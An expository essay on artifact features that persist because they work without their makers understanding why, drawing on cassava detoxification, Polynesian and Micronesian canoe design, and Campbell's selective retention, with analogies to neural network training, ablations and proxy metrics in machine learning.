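# Artifact features that persist because they work without anyone knowing why

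## What it means for a feature to work without being understood

Villagers in parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo grow bitter cassava, a starchy root, and soak it in water, generally for two days, before drying it. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC*, a study of a crippling leg disease linked to cyanide in the diet, describes this routine. Cassava contains linamarin, a compound that can release cyanide in the gut. *A retrospective cohort study on cassava food poisoning* lists prolonged soaking, along with peeling, grating, squeezing and thorough cooking, as an effective traditional way to reduce the cyanide in bitter roots. A cook there may soak her roots only because her mother did, and the soaking still reduces the cyanide even if she has never heard of linamarin.

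Many traditional boats, foods, instruments and tools have features that people copied for generations because they worked, though the copiers either could not explain them or explained them wrongly. Machine learning, in which programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules, has produced comparable features within a few decades. Engineers have adopted parts of their systems because test scores went up, and training has left chat programs with tendencies that nobody planned. In both settings, it is hard to tell whether a feature has lasted because it works or only because people kept copying it.

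### Artifacts and opaque features

Philosophers commonly define an artifact as an object that someone makes intentionally for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives three conditions: the maker acts intentionally, modifies some material, and has an end in view. Wood shavings are not artifacts, because the carver did not set out to make them, and neither is a stick that someone picks up and throws for a dog. Philosophers have also proposed software, languages and musical performances as artifacts, so the term can cover both a cassava meal and a computer program.

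The definition has borderline cases. People who walk the same line from kitchen to vegetable garden every day wear a path that nobody decided to make, and it is hard to see why that path should count for less than an identical one made on purpose. Some features of artifacts are like that path, in that a maker intended the artifact as a whole but nobody intended the feature.

A feature is any part, proportion, material or manufacturing step that a maker could change while leaving the rest of the artifact largely the same. It is opaque when the people who make or copy it do not understand what it contributes to how well the artifact works. Opacity is therefore relative to a group of people. For example, soaking food is opaque to a cook who follows custom but fairly transparent to a food chemist.

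Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of human culture, uses a closely related term. In extracts from his book *The Secret of Our Success*, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, he calls a procedure "causally opaque" when an individual cannot readily infer what its steps do, how they depend on each other or how much each one matters. Henrich's term concerns what a person could work out alone, while opacity in the sense above concerns what people actually know, which may include the purpose of a baffling step that a teacher explained.

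### Three grades of knowledge

People can know more or less about why a feature is worth keeping. Those who soak a poisonous food before eating it may know only that soaking helps. They may also know which outcome it improves, for instance that fewer people fall ill. Those who understand it fully also know the mechanism, that is, what the poison is and how soaking gets rid of it.

In economic history, Mokyr (2001), in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, uses "epistemic base" for the knowledge of nature on which a technique rests. The base can be narrow or wide, and at the narrow extreme people know only that the technique works. Because the base can widen gradually, the three grades are better read as points on a scale than as separate categories.

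The middle grade is important but easy to overlook. Henrich imagines a mother among the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, where women spend about a quarter of the day detoxifying manioc (cassava). She concludes that the long procedure is meant to remove the bitter taste. She drops the slow steps, tastes the result and finds nothing wrong, because boiling alone reduces the bitterness and prevents the immediate vomiting and diarrhoea. Years or decades later, her family develops the symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning. She knew that the procedure helped but was mistaken about the outcome it protected. The mother is hypothetical, but manioc that tastes fine can in fact be unsafe to eat over the long term.

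Mokyr argues that a technique is hard to improve, adapt to changed circumstances or put to new uses when its epistemic base is narrow, meaning that people know little about why it works. By his account, European inventors produced plenty of new devices before 1750, but progress in shipbuilding, textile machinery, firearms and pumps came in breakthroughs that then petered out. His claim is about sustained improvement, and people can still invent a technique by trial and error and use it well for centuries with almost no such knowledge.

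### Who lacks the explanation

"People do not know why a feature works" can describe three different situations. Often the makers do not know and outsiders later find out. Many Central American communities add ash to cornmeal, which releases niacin, a vitamin whose absence from the diet causes the disease pellagra. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, following Henrich, discusses the practice as a recipe that works for people who do not know why it works. *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (Sterelny, 2023) uses manioc processing as another example. Here the outsiders' chemistry gives independent grounds for believing that the feature does something.

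Makers may instead hold an explanation that is false. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt, believing that the bone could point the way to success. Henrich suggests another reason why the ritual might have helped. Caribou benefit from avoiding places where they have met hunters, so a hunter does best to be unpredictable, but people are bad at being unpredictable on purpose. Following the cracks makes the choice of where to hunt close to random. Henrich's argument rests on the logic of pursuit and evasion, not on a count of kills with and without the bone. The ritual is a weaker example of a false belief attached to a useful practice than it first appears, because its usefulness is a conjecture.

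If Henrich is right about the Naskapi, the false belief was also useful. Hunters who learned that the bone could not foretell anything would probably have dropped the ritual or overridden it with their own hunches. Sterelny makes a related point about recipes such as manioc processing, arguing that people do best when they realise they do not know why the recipe works, because they are then less tempted to tinker with it.

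Other features remain unexplained, even by outsiders. Several components of modern language models, the programs behind chat systems, have gone unexplained for years at a time. Engineers could measure an improvement, but specialists either had no explanation for it or disagreed about the explanations proposed. The case for such a feature depends entirely on the measurements and whether they capture the outcome people care about.

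### Selective retention

A feature that nobody understands can still spread and improve through selective retention, in which people keep and copy the variants that did better on some test and drop the others. The psychologist Donald Campbell influentially described this process as "blind variation and systematic selective retention". According to Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, it requires a source of variants, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve and copy the ones selected.

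*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* uses arrowheads as an example. Small differences in shape arise by intent or by accident. Some spoil the arrowhead and others make it more useful. If younger hunters tend to copy the arrowheads of successful hunters, the better shapes become common, and the next small differences are variations on those shapes.

People can change, test and copy an arrow's shape without being able to explain why it works. A slip of the hand can alter the design just as a theory can. The arrow then brings the animal down or fails to, whatever the archer believes about it. Copying the arrow takes an eye for its shape and the skill to reproduce it. Campbell compared this process to the evolution of human and octopus eyes, which are very well suited to seeing although no cell or gene in them was ever aware of it. He argued that customs and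 techniques can build up in the same way, as "uncomprehended functional recipes" that none of the people who pass them on properly understand.

Campbell described his address as quasi-scientific speculation and thought the case most convincing for tools and weapons, which the physical environment helps select directly. Psychologists have since tested the idea with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant starts from what the previous one passed on. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex et al., 2019) reports chains in which successive participants improved a physical device without coming to understand it. The result does not show how much causal reasoning contributes outside the laboratory, a question the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats as unsettled.

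The copying has to favour what works. If people copied only what most of their neighbours did, a small improvement would never spread. But people seldom see the merits of a single feature directly. They see that a family is healthy or a hunter successful, and imitate that family or hunter. Campbell called such a substitute for the real test a "vicarious selector", and he granted that such selection can go wrong.

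People who cannot tell which parts of a procedure matter have to preserve all of it, including any useless parts, and Campbell accepted that traditions also carry these. A hitchhiking feature spreads because it comes along with another feature that people select, not because it is useful itself. A second limit is that selection fits a practice to past conditions, as Campbell stressed, so the practice may become useless or harmful if those conditions change. People who know only that it has always helped will find this hard to notice.

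Sterelny suggests that opaque features are more likely to turn up in recipes than in skills. A novice can reproduce a recipe step by step because it is a fixed sequence, but a skilled person must cope with situations she has never met. No two lumps of stone fracture alike, so nobody can make a stone handaxe by following a formula, and an expert tracker can read combinations of tracks that she has never seen. Experts understand some of what they do, although Sterelny notes that their understanding is rarely complete and not always accurate. A skilled craft is therefore likely to include some features that the maker adjusts with good reason and others that she leaves as she found them.

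When selective retention goes on for long enough, it produces cumulative cultural evolution, in which people copy and modify designs over generations until they have ones that no one person could have invented. Sterelny's example is the Inuit *kakivak*, a three-pronged barbed fishing spear that descends from something like a sharpened stick through a series of innovations, each difficult in itself. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce the idea to four requirements: someone changes a behaviour or its product, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements accumulate. The last requirement excludes a novelty that spreads but is not improved further. For example, meerkat pups learn from adults to eat the hard-boiled eggs that experimenters provide, but the tradition does not develop beyond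 that.

"Performance" in the third requirement means whatever the people concerned want or value in the thing, such as the sharpness of a blade, the efficiency of a route or the beauty of a dress. Mesoudi and Thornton treat it as a proxy for fitness, though a practice may steadily improve by its users' standards while doing nothing for their survival, or even harming it.

A feature's intended function can differ from its selected function. The intended function is what a maker or designer meant the feature to do. The selected function is the past effect that explains why people kept and copied it. For example, cooks might soak cassava to make it taste better, even though the practice spread because families who soaked their roots stayed healthy and their neighbours imitated them. The intended function of soaking would then be to remove bitterness, and its selected function would be to remove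 poison.

### The machine-learning counterparts

A neural network is a long calculation that contains a great many adjustable numbers, known as parameters. Engineers arrange the calculation in layers. In the simplest kind, a layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of parameters *W*, adds a further list of parameters *b*, and applies some simple function *f* to the result:

*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

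The function *f* might just replace every negative number with zero. The output *y* becomes the input of the next layer. People choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the form of *f* and how the pieces connect. Nobody sets the parameters one by one, since a large language model has billions of them.

Training sets them. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. A language model in its first phase of training assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text (strictly, to words and fragments of words), and its loss on each one is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 a loss of about 0.11. The computer works out how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, and then shifts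 all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. With *θ* for the parameters, *L* for the loss and *η* for a small step size, the basic rule is

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*(old))

where ∇*L* is the list of those calculated sensitivities. The computer repeats the step an enormous number of times. The rule contains no term for what a parameter is for. It takes account only of the effect on the loss.

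Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of score, a reward assigned to each output the model produces. Training adjusts the parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. For chat models, engineers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward.

Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. They test whether one component matters by performing an ablation, which means removing or altering the component, usually retraining the network, and measuring how performance changes. Henrich's imaginary mother carried out an ablation when she left out the slow steps. As her experiment shows, an ablation can establish that a component helps on the outcome the experimenter measured, but it does not by itself reveal the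 mechanism, and it cannot reveal effects on outcomes that nobody measured.

She went wrong by using bitterness as a proxy for safety. A proxy metric is a measured score that stands in for the outcome people care about. Machine learning depends on proxies because training and comparison both need numbers. A benchmark score stands in for usefulness in practice, and a predicted preference stands in for a good answer. When the proxy and the outcome diverge, a feature can be kept because it improves the proxy, even if it doesn't improve the outcome.

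In machine learning, both people and training retain features. People retain components: after one group reports that a new kind of layer raised its scores, other groups build it into their own networks, and it spreads through papers and shared code. Training retains changes to the parameters that lowered the loss or raised the reward, and those changes can add up to a trait that no engineer asked for. This fits Campbell's scheme loosely in one respect, because he had blind variation in mind, and the training rule above calculates a direction for every parameter in advance instead of trying out variants and discarding the failures. Reinforcement learning comes closer, since the model produces varied outputs and the reward sorts them afterwards.

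## Boat hulls and canoe fittings

In 1908 the French philosopher Émile-Auguste Chartier, who wrote as Alain, applied Darwin's reasoning to boats. He argued that every boat is a copy of another boat, and that nobody will copy a very badly made one because it will sink after a voyage or two. He concluded that the sea shapes boats, because the ones that work survive and the others are destroyed. Rogers and Ehrlich quote the passage in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008), though they learned of it only after choosing Polynesian canoes for a statistical test of much the same idea. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has also used the boat example, in an account of function that a later section discusses.

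### What the sea can select

Alain's premises are that builders copy existing boats and that very bad boats sink before anyone can copy them. His conclusion also requires the usual conditions for selective retention: boats vary, copies resemble their models, and sinkings depend at least partly on design. If storms sank good and bad boats equally often, the survivors would be no better than the original fleet. As with arrowheads, the builders need not understand why the better designs work.

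Alain wrote only about very badly made boats, and most rival designs probably differ by much less. Small differences can still matter over time. Suppose a fleet contains equal numbers of two designs, that 4% of one and 8% of the other sink each year, and that builders replace the losses by copying surviving boats at random. Each year, the ratio of the riskier design to the safer one falls to 0.92/0.96, or about 95.8%, of its previous value. The riskier design falls from half of the fleet to about 30% after 20 years and 11% after 50, even if nobody notices that it sinks more often.

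Alain's argument applies only to features that affect whether a boat sinks. A canoe that is slow or awkward to steer may return from every voyage, so the sea won't eliminate it, though its crew may object to it. Builders can also refuse to copy a boat that nearly sank, or alter a hull on purpose to fix a fault. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, distinguish such "agentic" forces from blind ones like chance and natural selection. They find it entirely plausible that Polynesian voyagers with better boats more often survived to pass on their designs. But they add that human inventions, unlike genetic mutations, need not be random with respect to how well they work, and that a learner can try two variants and keep the better one. Alain's argument therefore shows that the sea could improve boats without anyone's judgement, but how much it did so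 is a historical question.

### Canoe traits on eleven island groups

Polynesia is a good place to look for an answer because one cultural group colonised the region, beginning some 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, and spread out into related societies that lived in relative isolation. Rogers and Ehrlich compared the canoes of ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. They drew on *Canoes of Oceania*, a three-volume survey that Alfred Haddon and James Hornell compiled in the 1930s from early explorers' accounts, museum canoes and miniature replicas. They left out designs that showed later Asian or European influence, and recorded each remaining trait as present or absent in each island group. After removing 18 traits that largely duplicated others, they had 134.

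Rogers and Ehrlich classed 96 of the 134 canoe traits as functional because they might affect whether a crew survived a trip. These included strengthening ribs, sewn planks and the fastenings of the outrigger, a timber that lies parallel to the hull and steadies it. They classed the other 38, such as shell inlay, painted paddles and carved figureheads, as symbolic and presumed that these made no difference to survival.

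For every pair of island groups they calculated a Jaccard distance for each kind of trait:

*d* = (number of traits that only one of the two groups has) / (number of traits that at least one of them has)

If one group's canoes have functional traits A, B, C and D and another's have B, C, D and E, the groups differ on two of the five traits, so the functional distance between them is 2/5, or 0.4. If the first group has symbolic traits P, Q and R and the second has R and S, they differ on three of the four, so the symbolic distance is 0.75. The measure ignores traits that both groups lack, because a shared absence often means that no change happened between the two. Eleven island groups make 55 pairs, each with one functional and one symbolic distance. Since the societies had a common origin, Rogers and Ehrlich took larger distances to mean faster change.

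They first applied a sign test, which considers only which of a pair's two distances is larger. If both kinds of trait changed at the same rate, each should be larger about half the time. The symbolic distances were larger so often that chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about 13 times in a billion. But that calculation requires the 55 pairs to be independent, which they are not, because every island group belongs to ten of them. If Hawaiian decoration were unusual, for example, it would enlarge ten symbolic distances at once.

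To allow for this, they shuffled the labels 10,000 times. Each time, a computer divided the 134 traits at random into sets of 96 and 38, recalculated all the distances and compared the two sets with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference as well as its direction. Only 56 shuffles gave a result at least as extreme as the real one, a probability of 0.0056. That is much higher than the sign test's probability, but it is more trustworthy because every shuffle keeps the same islands and the same overlaps between pairs.

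### Reading slow change as selection

Proteins that matter more for survival and reproduction tend to evolve more slowly, because most changes make them work worse and selection removes those changes. Geneticists call this purifying selection. Rogers and Ehrlich interpret the canoe result in the same way. Once a hull or lashing works, most departures from it will be worse, and crews who adopt them will catch fewer fish, fail to reach new islands or die at sea. The pressure could have been severe, since potentially around half the people on long voyages died in the simulations they cite. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* compares Bantu and Austronesian societies and also reports that traits with a more direct basis in the environment evolved more slowly than social and political ones.

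Rogers and Ehrlich predicted only that functional and symbolic traits would change at different rates. They allowed that functional traits could change faster, because selection can also spread a useful new design quickly. Their finding that functional traits changed more slowly is good evidence against equal rates, but weaker evidence for the particular kind of selection they inferred.

The comparison also shows only that functional traits changed more slowly than symbolic ones, which may have changed unusually fast. Rogers and Ehrlich suggest that islanders may have deliberately altered their decorations to set themselves apart from other groups. A follow-up study, *Inferring population histories using cultural data* (Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich 2009), describes the symbolic traits as probably subject to cultural selection for rapid divergence. If so, functional traits might seem to change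 slowly by comparison even if failures at sea had eliminated hardly any designs. To rule this out, researchers would need a third set of traits that neither affected survival nor marked identity.

The results also depend on how researchers divide canoes into traits. Someone who records "carved figurehead" as a single trait will count two islands with different figureheads as alike, while someone who lists each style separately will count them as different. Shuffling the labels cannot correct for this. It shows that the division into functional and symbolic traits makes a difference, but that difference could come from the canoes' history or from how finely the researchers described each kind of trait.

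Even if selection held functional traits steady, people may have done the selecting. Rogers and Ehrlich accept that islanders would have taken care to keep effective designs, and that this could have produced the same pattern. In *Canoes and cultural evolution*, a commentary published alongside their paper, the archaeologist Stephen Shennan describes two ways in which good designs could have prevailed. The makers and users of poor canoes may have drowned more often, so that their designs were lost. Or people may have watched different canoes perform and copied the ones they thought more effective, which he calls "results bias". The second process could work much faster, so he suggests that its speed might eventually help researchers tell the two apart.

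Shennan also notes that designs could change slowly either because builders rarely innovated or because nearly all their innovations failed. Only the second explanation involves removing worse variants. A community that forbade changes to a lashing would keep it just as stable, whether or not it was the best one available.

Canoes on different islands might also resemble each other because builders independently found the same solution. Bejan, Ferber and Lorente (2020), in *Convergent Evolution of Boats with Sails*, collected measurements of one hundred models of sailing boat, with masses from about 100 to 100,000 kilograms. Across that range, length rose in proportion to width, width in proportion to depth below the waterline, and mast height in proportion to length. They argue that physics predicts these ratios. Where it does, builders in two island groups could have changed their hulls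 a lot and still ended up with similar ones, and a Jaccard distance would count that similarity as a lack of change.

Macdonald, Blanco-Portillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, conclude that selection on the structural traits of canoes is still hard to separate from biases in what people choose to copy.

The canoe data also contain no measure of what builders understood. A carver who knew how a rib strengthened a hull and one who added it because his father did would produce the same entry in the table. Outsiders do not know the function of some traits. Rogers and Ehrlich mention that the lashings and booms of Tahitian outriggers varied greatly. The differences may have suited different waves or merely different materials, and nobody preserved the knowledge needed to tell which. These traits count as functional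 because they could plausibly matter at sea, but no one has shown that each of them did.

### Settlement, timber and trade

Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, took a different approach to the same canoes. They merged or dropped traits according to the practical details of canoe design, which left 65, and then asked what best predicted whether an island group had a given trait. Their candidates were the order in which people settled the islands, the type of island and whether it had a reef, its land area, and its trading links after settlement. They compared 27 statistical models of the general form

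logit Pr(*x*(*t*,*i*) = 1) = *a*(*t*) + *Z*(*i*)*B*

Here *x*(*t*,*i*) is 1 if island group *i* has trait *t* and 0 if not. *a*(*t*) reflects how common the trait is overall, *Z*(*i*) lists facts about the island group's history and ecology, and *B* contains the weight of each fact in the model. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the sum on the right can take any value.

Models that combined settlement history with ecology did far better than those that used either alone. For all 65 traits together, the four best models all combined the two and received 99% of the statistical weight, a measure of each model's support relative to the others. The best model, with 67%, used only settlement sequence and island type. No model explained decorative traits convincingly. That contrast fits the idea that decoration follows other rules, but the evidence is thin because only four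 of the 65 traits were decorative.

Canoe traits tended to disappear when people settled high islands with reefs. Hawaii had 24 of the 65 traits and New Zealand had 23, compared with 34 in Fiji. Beheim and Bell suggest that many of the traits were adaptations to a shortage of materials. Builders on low islands such as the Tuamotus had to lash planks together. Most Polynesians used narrow logs, which made hulls that capsized easily without an outrigger or a second hull. Māori builders in New Zealand had much larger trees and no longer needed either, and both designs vanished there after regular long-distance voyaging ended.

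If this explanation is right, people kept outriggers where hulls needed steadying and gave them up where they did not. That pattern is hard to explain by habitual copying alone, so it is better evidence of function than slow change is. A functional trait need not be stable, because its usefulness depends on the timber and the voyage. Beheim and Bell suggest, however, that large populations with many designers may have replaced older designs with new ones. Anthropologists have also concentrated on designs that travelled across Polynesia and may have recorded too few of the inventions unique to Hawaii and New Zealand, in which case some of the apparent loss reflects gaps in the records.

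There are also clear historical cases of builders choosing what to copy. Fijians built a large double canoe, the *ndrua*, with a Micronesian rig that let the crew swap bow and stern when sailing against the wind. Tongans and Samoans then based their own canoes on the Fijian one. Society Islanders employed canoe builders from the Tuamotus. These boats were copies, as Alain said, but people chose the models from abroad, apparently on their merits. Trade nevertheless added little to Beheim and Bell's predictions. They suspect that their sample and coding missed the spread of these rigs, since oral histories strongly support it.

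Canoe designs can also disappear for reasons unrelated to how well they sail. The first settlers of Eastern Polynesia's archipelagos must have come in large double-hulled canoes, according to *Social and Ecological Factors Affect Long-Term Resilience of Voyaging Canoes*, yet some of those societies no longer had such canoes when Europeans arrived. Some scholars blame deforestation, because ocean-going hulls required the largest trees. In the Society Islands, where the big canoes survived, only high-ranking chiefs could afford the specialists who built them, and a canoe's size displayed its owner's rank. Hull size there was both functional and symbolic, so it does not fit neatly into either of Rogers and Ehrlich's categories.

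### What canoe carvers know

Lamotrek, an atoll in Micronesia, is one of the few places in the Pacific where people still carve traditional canoes and sail them long distances without instruments. *Canoe-carving, Lamotrek style* (Penny, 2021) describes their methods. Simon Penny, a sculptor and amateur shipwright, learned about these methods during a short stay on the island of Yap in 2017. His account of the building process follows interviews with Peter Itiral, a trained carver who had not built a canoe for some time. The evidence is detailed but comes from few people.

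The carvers use no drawings, numbers or standard units. They cut a string to the length of the keel and fold it in half three times to mark off eight equal sections. The nine points at the folds and ends are called "the nine men", and they help the carver remember the stages of construction. The carvers use fixed procedures to derive the other proportions from this string, including the depth of the hull, the length of the crossbeams and the height of the mast. Each carver also measures a second string around his own hand and uses it as another ruler. As a result, all canoes of one type are scale models of each other, from a child's toy to a war canoe.

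A carver can follow these procedures without knowing why the mast should be a certain fraction of the keel. The string preserves the ratio accurately enough for selection to act on it. This part of the craft resembles what Sterelny calls a recipe.

Other parts call for judgement. A tree on the windward side of an island leans, so its soft heartwood lies off-centre, and the carver positions the hull in the trunk so that carving removes the heartwood. He checks both ends of the felled log for splits and keeps any he finds away from points of high stress, such as the notch where the prow fits. For a side plank he looks for a limb whose curve matches the canoe's, because wood is strongest when the grain follows the shape. He uses light breadfruit wood for the hull and heavy mangrove for the outrigger, which acts as a counterweight against the wind. The makers know what each of these choices achieves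 and at least part of how it works.

The hull's finer shape is harder to assess. Lamotrek canoes have a flat edge about three inches wide on the underwater part of the prow, where a smooth taper might seem better. Penny's informants told him that this edge was crucial for manoeuvring when the steering oar was beside it. They could name the outcome that the feature improves, which is the second of the three grades of knowledge. Penny cautions that only careful testing in a flow tank would show whether they are right. He is similarly cautious about the claim that shallow hollows along the hull recover energy from the bow wave.

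Penny also argues that the designs show a sophisticated understanding of hydrodynamics. For example, the two sides of the hull differ in shape, which he says offsets the drag of the outrigger that would otherwise pull the canoe off course. The shape may do that, but it is poor evidence of what the carver understands, because selective retention could produce the same hull without that understanding. Penny set out to record how people build canoes. Unlike the researchers who questioned Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, he did not systematically ask carvers the reason for each proportion.

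When Penny asked about innovation in design, his guide Larry Riegetal replied, "we don't copy the canoes that don't come back". The remark is very close to Alain's argument, except that Riegetal describes builders as doing the selecting. A builder who follows this rule needs to know only which canoes returned. He may sometimes reject a good design because of a storm or a navigator's mistake, but over many voyages the rule will favour seaworthy boats.

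### Carvings that may steady the canoe

Knowledge of a feature's function can also fade while people go on making the feature. Designers working on new forms of *waka*, the Māori canoe, investigated whether its carved prow and stern pieces moderate its movement through the water. They talked with canoe experts, studied historic hulls and images, and built and tested a canoe. They concluded that the carvings help stabilise the canoe, and that builders no longer consciously use this knowledge, although it survives in the canoes and in oral tradition. If they are right, a feature like this may have begun as a deliberate solution, even though its present makers copy it for other reasons.

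The claim also affects the statistics, because Rogers and Ehrlich used the carved figurehead of a Māori war canoe as an example of a symbolic trait. Reclassifying such carvings as functional could widen or narrow the gap between functional and symbolic traits, depending on how much the carvings vary from island to island. A canoe's distinctive profile could also have affected survival, because it may have helped people identify approaching parties from a distance in wartime, as Rogers and Ehrlich had already noted.

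Sailors could test the steadying effect most directly by taking out the same hull with its carved pieces, with plain pieces of equal weight, and with neither, and measuring how much it pitched and rolled each time. If the plain pieces steadied the hull as well as the carved ones, the weight at each end would be functional, and the carved pattern could still be purely decorative.

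## Processing steps for cassava, maize and nardoo

Recipes are easier to study than carved canoe prows, because a chemist can measure the poison or vitamin content of a food after each step, while testing whether a prow steadies a canoe requires taking canoes to sea. In extracts reprinted by the University of Notre Dame, Henrich names cassava, maize and nardoo, an Australian fern, as foods whose preparation works only if people copy all the steps faithfully. Chemical evidence supports this claim well for cassava, partly for maize and only doubtfully for nardoo. For all three foods, it is harder to establish what the cooks knew.

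### How bitter roots release cyanide

An intact cassava root contains little free cyanide. Most of the potential poison is in cyanogenic glucosides, compounds that combine a sugar with a cyanide-bearing group. About 95% of these are linamarin, according to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*, and the rest are a close relative of it. The root also contains linamarase, an enzyme that splits linamarin, but the two substances sit in separate compartments of the plant's tissue. Chewing, grating or pounding breaks the compartments and mixes them. The reaction then runs in two stages:

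linamarin + water → glucose + acetone cyanohydrin

acetone cyanohydrin → acetone + hydrogen cyanide

Hydrogen cyanide boils at about 26 °C and dissolves readily in water, so it evaporates or washes away. A cook therefore makes cassava root safe by getting it to release the cyanide before anyone eats it.

Pounding or crushing cassava removes the glucosides most effectively, but the result also depends on the other steps, their order and often how long they last. Order matters partly because heat destroys the enzyme that breaks down linamarin, so boiling large pieces straight away leaves much of the linamarin inside them. Soaking whole roots is slower than crushing them because they have to soften and ferment for several days before enough of their cells break open.

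### The Tukanoan sequence

Tukanoan women scrape and grate cassava roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink. The starch and fibre have to stand for two more days before the women bake them into bread. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages. Mercier and Morin report in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that it fell at every stage until the amount left was negligible. The wait therefore removes some of the poison too. The measurements do not show how much illness the last reduction prevents, because that depends partly on what else people eat.

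Henrich argues that a girl learning the recipe would be unlikely to discover for herself why its steps matter. She would rarely, if ever, have seen anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the recipe prevents it. Even if swollen necks and nerve damage were common around her, she would struggle to connect them with a food that most people had eaten for years without apparent harm. She could not rely on taste either, as Henrich shows with his example of an imaginary mother who drops the slow steps. He concludes that people keep such steps because they trust what they inherited more than their own judgement.

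He argues that a cook could hardly discover the long-term benefit of the full process on her own, and that she keeps to it out of faith in tradition. Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin, who study how people evaluate and pass on ideas, largely accept the first claim and dispute the second. They point out that anyone can notice that the early steps make the food less bitter and stop it from causing violent sickness. These are also the laborious steps, so Tukanoan women spend most of their quarter of a day of manioc work on steps whose benefit they can taste.

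Waiting takes time but almost no work. When Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether waiting changed the taste, she said it did. The mash ferments during the delay, which makes the bread sourer and its texture more bread-like. Tukanoans prefer this bread, and often comment on how well a particular woman makes it. A cook who wanted praise for her bread would have good reason to wait two days, even if she had never heard of chronic poisoning.

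Mercier and Morin write as though cooks boil the manioc before the two-day wait, but in Henrich's account they boil only the liquid. If Henrich is right, the starch and fibre may still be somewhat bitter when the wait begins, and a woman who baked them at once might notice bitterness as well as a lack of sourness.

Mercier and Morin also concede that the custom could have produced the preference. Tukanoans may like sour bread because they grew up with it, in which case generations of copying came before the taste. Mercier and Morin suggest giving people from various cultures bread made with and without the wait. If people who had never eaten manioc bread also preferred the fermented kind, there would be less need to explain the custom by conformity.

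If cooks do follow taste, sourness is an example of what Campbell called a vicarious selector, a substitute for the real test. It is a better substitute than the absence of bitterness, because a sour taste takes days to develop, and cyanide goes on escaping during those days. (Henrich makes a related argument about spices as a protection against infected food, which a later section examines.)

### What growers know about bitter roots

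Farmers in Malawi sort cassava into two groups, *vyakubaba* ("bitter") and *vyakuzizra* ("cool"), according to how dangerous they think the raw roots are. They process the bitter kind before eating it. *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* tested this classification. Twenty-eight farmers predicted the taste of the cultivars they grew, and the researchers compared taste with glucoside levels in 492 roots from the ten most common cultivars. The more bitter roots tended to contain more of the poison. These farmers know that processing protects them from something harmful, and taste is a fairly reliable sign of which roots need it.

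Tukanoans could avoid much of the problem by growing the low-cyanide cassava they already have, but they mostly plant the toxic kind. In *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, Wilson and Dufour (2002) tested whether toxic cultivars produce more food in a Tukanoan settlement. In a later chapter, *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* (2017), they conclude that higher yields may explain the preference. They also studied the growers' own views through interviews, taste tests and pile-sorting exercises. Tukanoan women choose a variety mainly by the food they intend to make from it.

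This is evidence against the idea that cassava growers follow custom blindly. The women choose a crop that takes more work than an available alternative, and they choose it with a particular dish in mind. But their reasons concern which variety to plant, while Henrich's argument concerns how it is later prepared. A woman could know why she grows bitter manioc without knowing that the two-day wait protects her family from nerve damage.

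Tukanoan cooks therefore seem to have the second grade of knowledge about grating and washing, since the outcomes are obvious. They also know that waiting makes better bread, but there is no sign that they know the outcome of waiting that matters most for health. The evidence for this is fairly good but second-hand. It comes from Dufour's long experience with the community and her memory of what people said about bread, not from a study that asked cooks why they wait.

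### Konzo and shortened soaking

Most people in Kahemba, in the south-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, live by growing cassava. Women soak the bitter roots, for which three to four nights is recommended, then dry them in the sun for a day or two and pound them into flour. Many families shorten this process during a drought or when traders are buying a lot of cassava. According to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, signs of poisoning then appear because cyanide compounds remain in the roots.

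The most serious result is konzo, the leg disease mentioned at the beginning. It develops within a week in a previously healthy person, leaves the legs permanently stiff and weak, and then gets no worse. People with mild cases can walk unaided, others need one or two sticks, and the worst affected cannot walk. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* reports that prevalence in affected areas is usually 1 to 5% but sometimes reaches 20%.

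Nobody knows the total number of konzo cases. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, found 6,788 in papers published up to 2009, but they cite an estimate, based on unofficial reports, of at least 100,000 by 2000. Records of other kinds of cassava poisoning are worse. More than 800 million people rely on cassava as a staple, yet *World Health Organization estimates of the global and regional disease burden* describes the data on acute poisoning as too poor to support any estimate.

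The evidence that cyanide contributes to konzo is strong. The body converts cyanide into thiocyanate and excretes it in urine, so doctors can use urine tests to estimate how much cyanide people have been eating. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* cites one dataset in which there were more new cases of konzo in months when more children had high thiocyanate levels. Both rose in the dry season, when families harvest cassava, and fell in the wet season.

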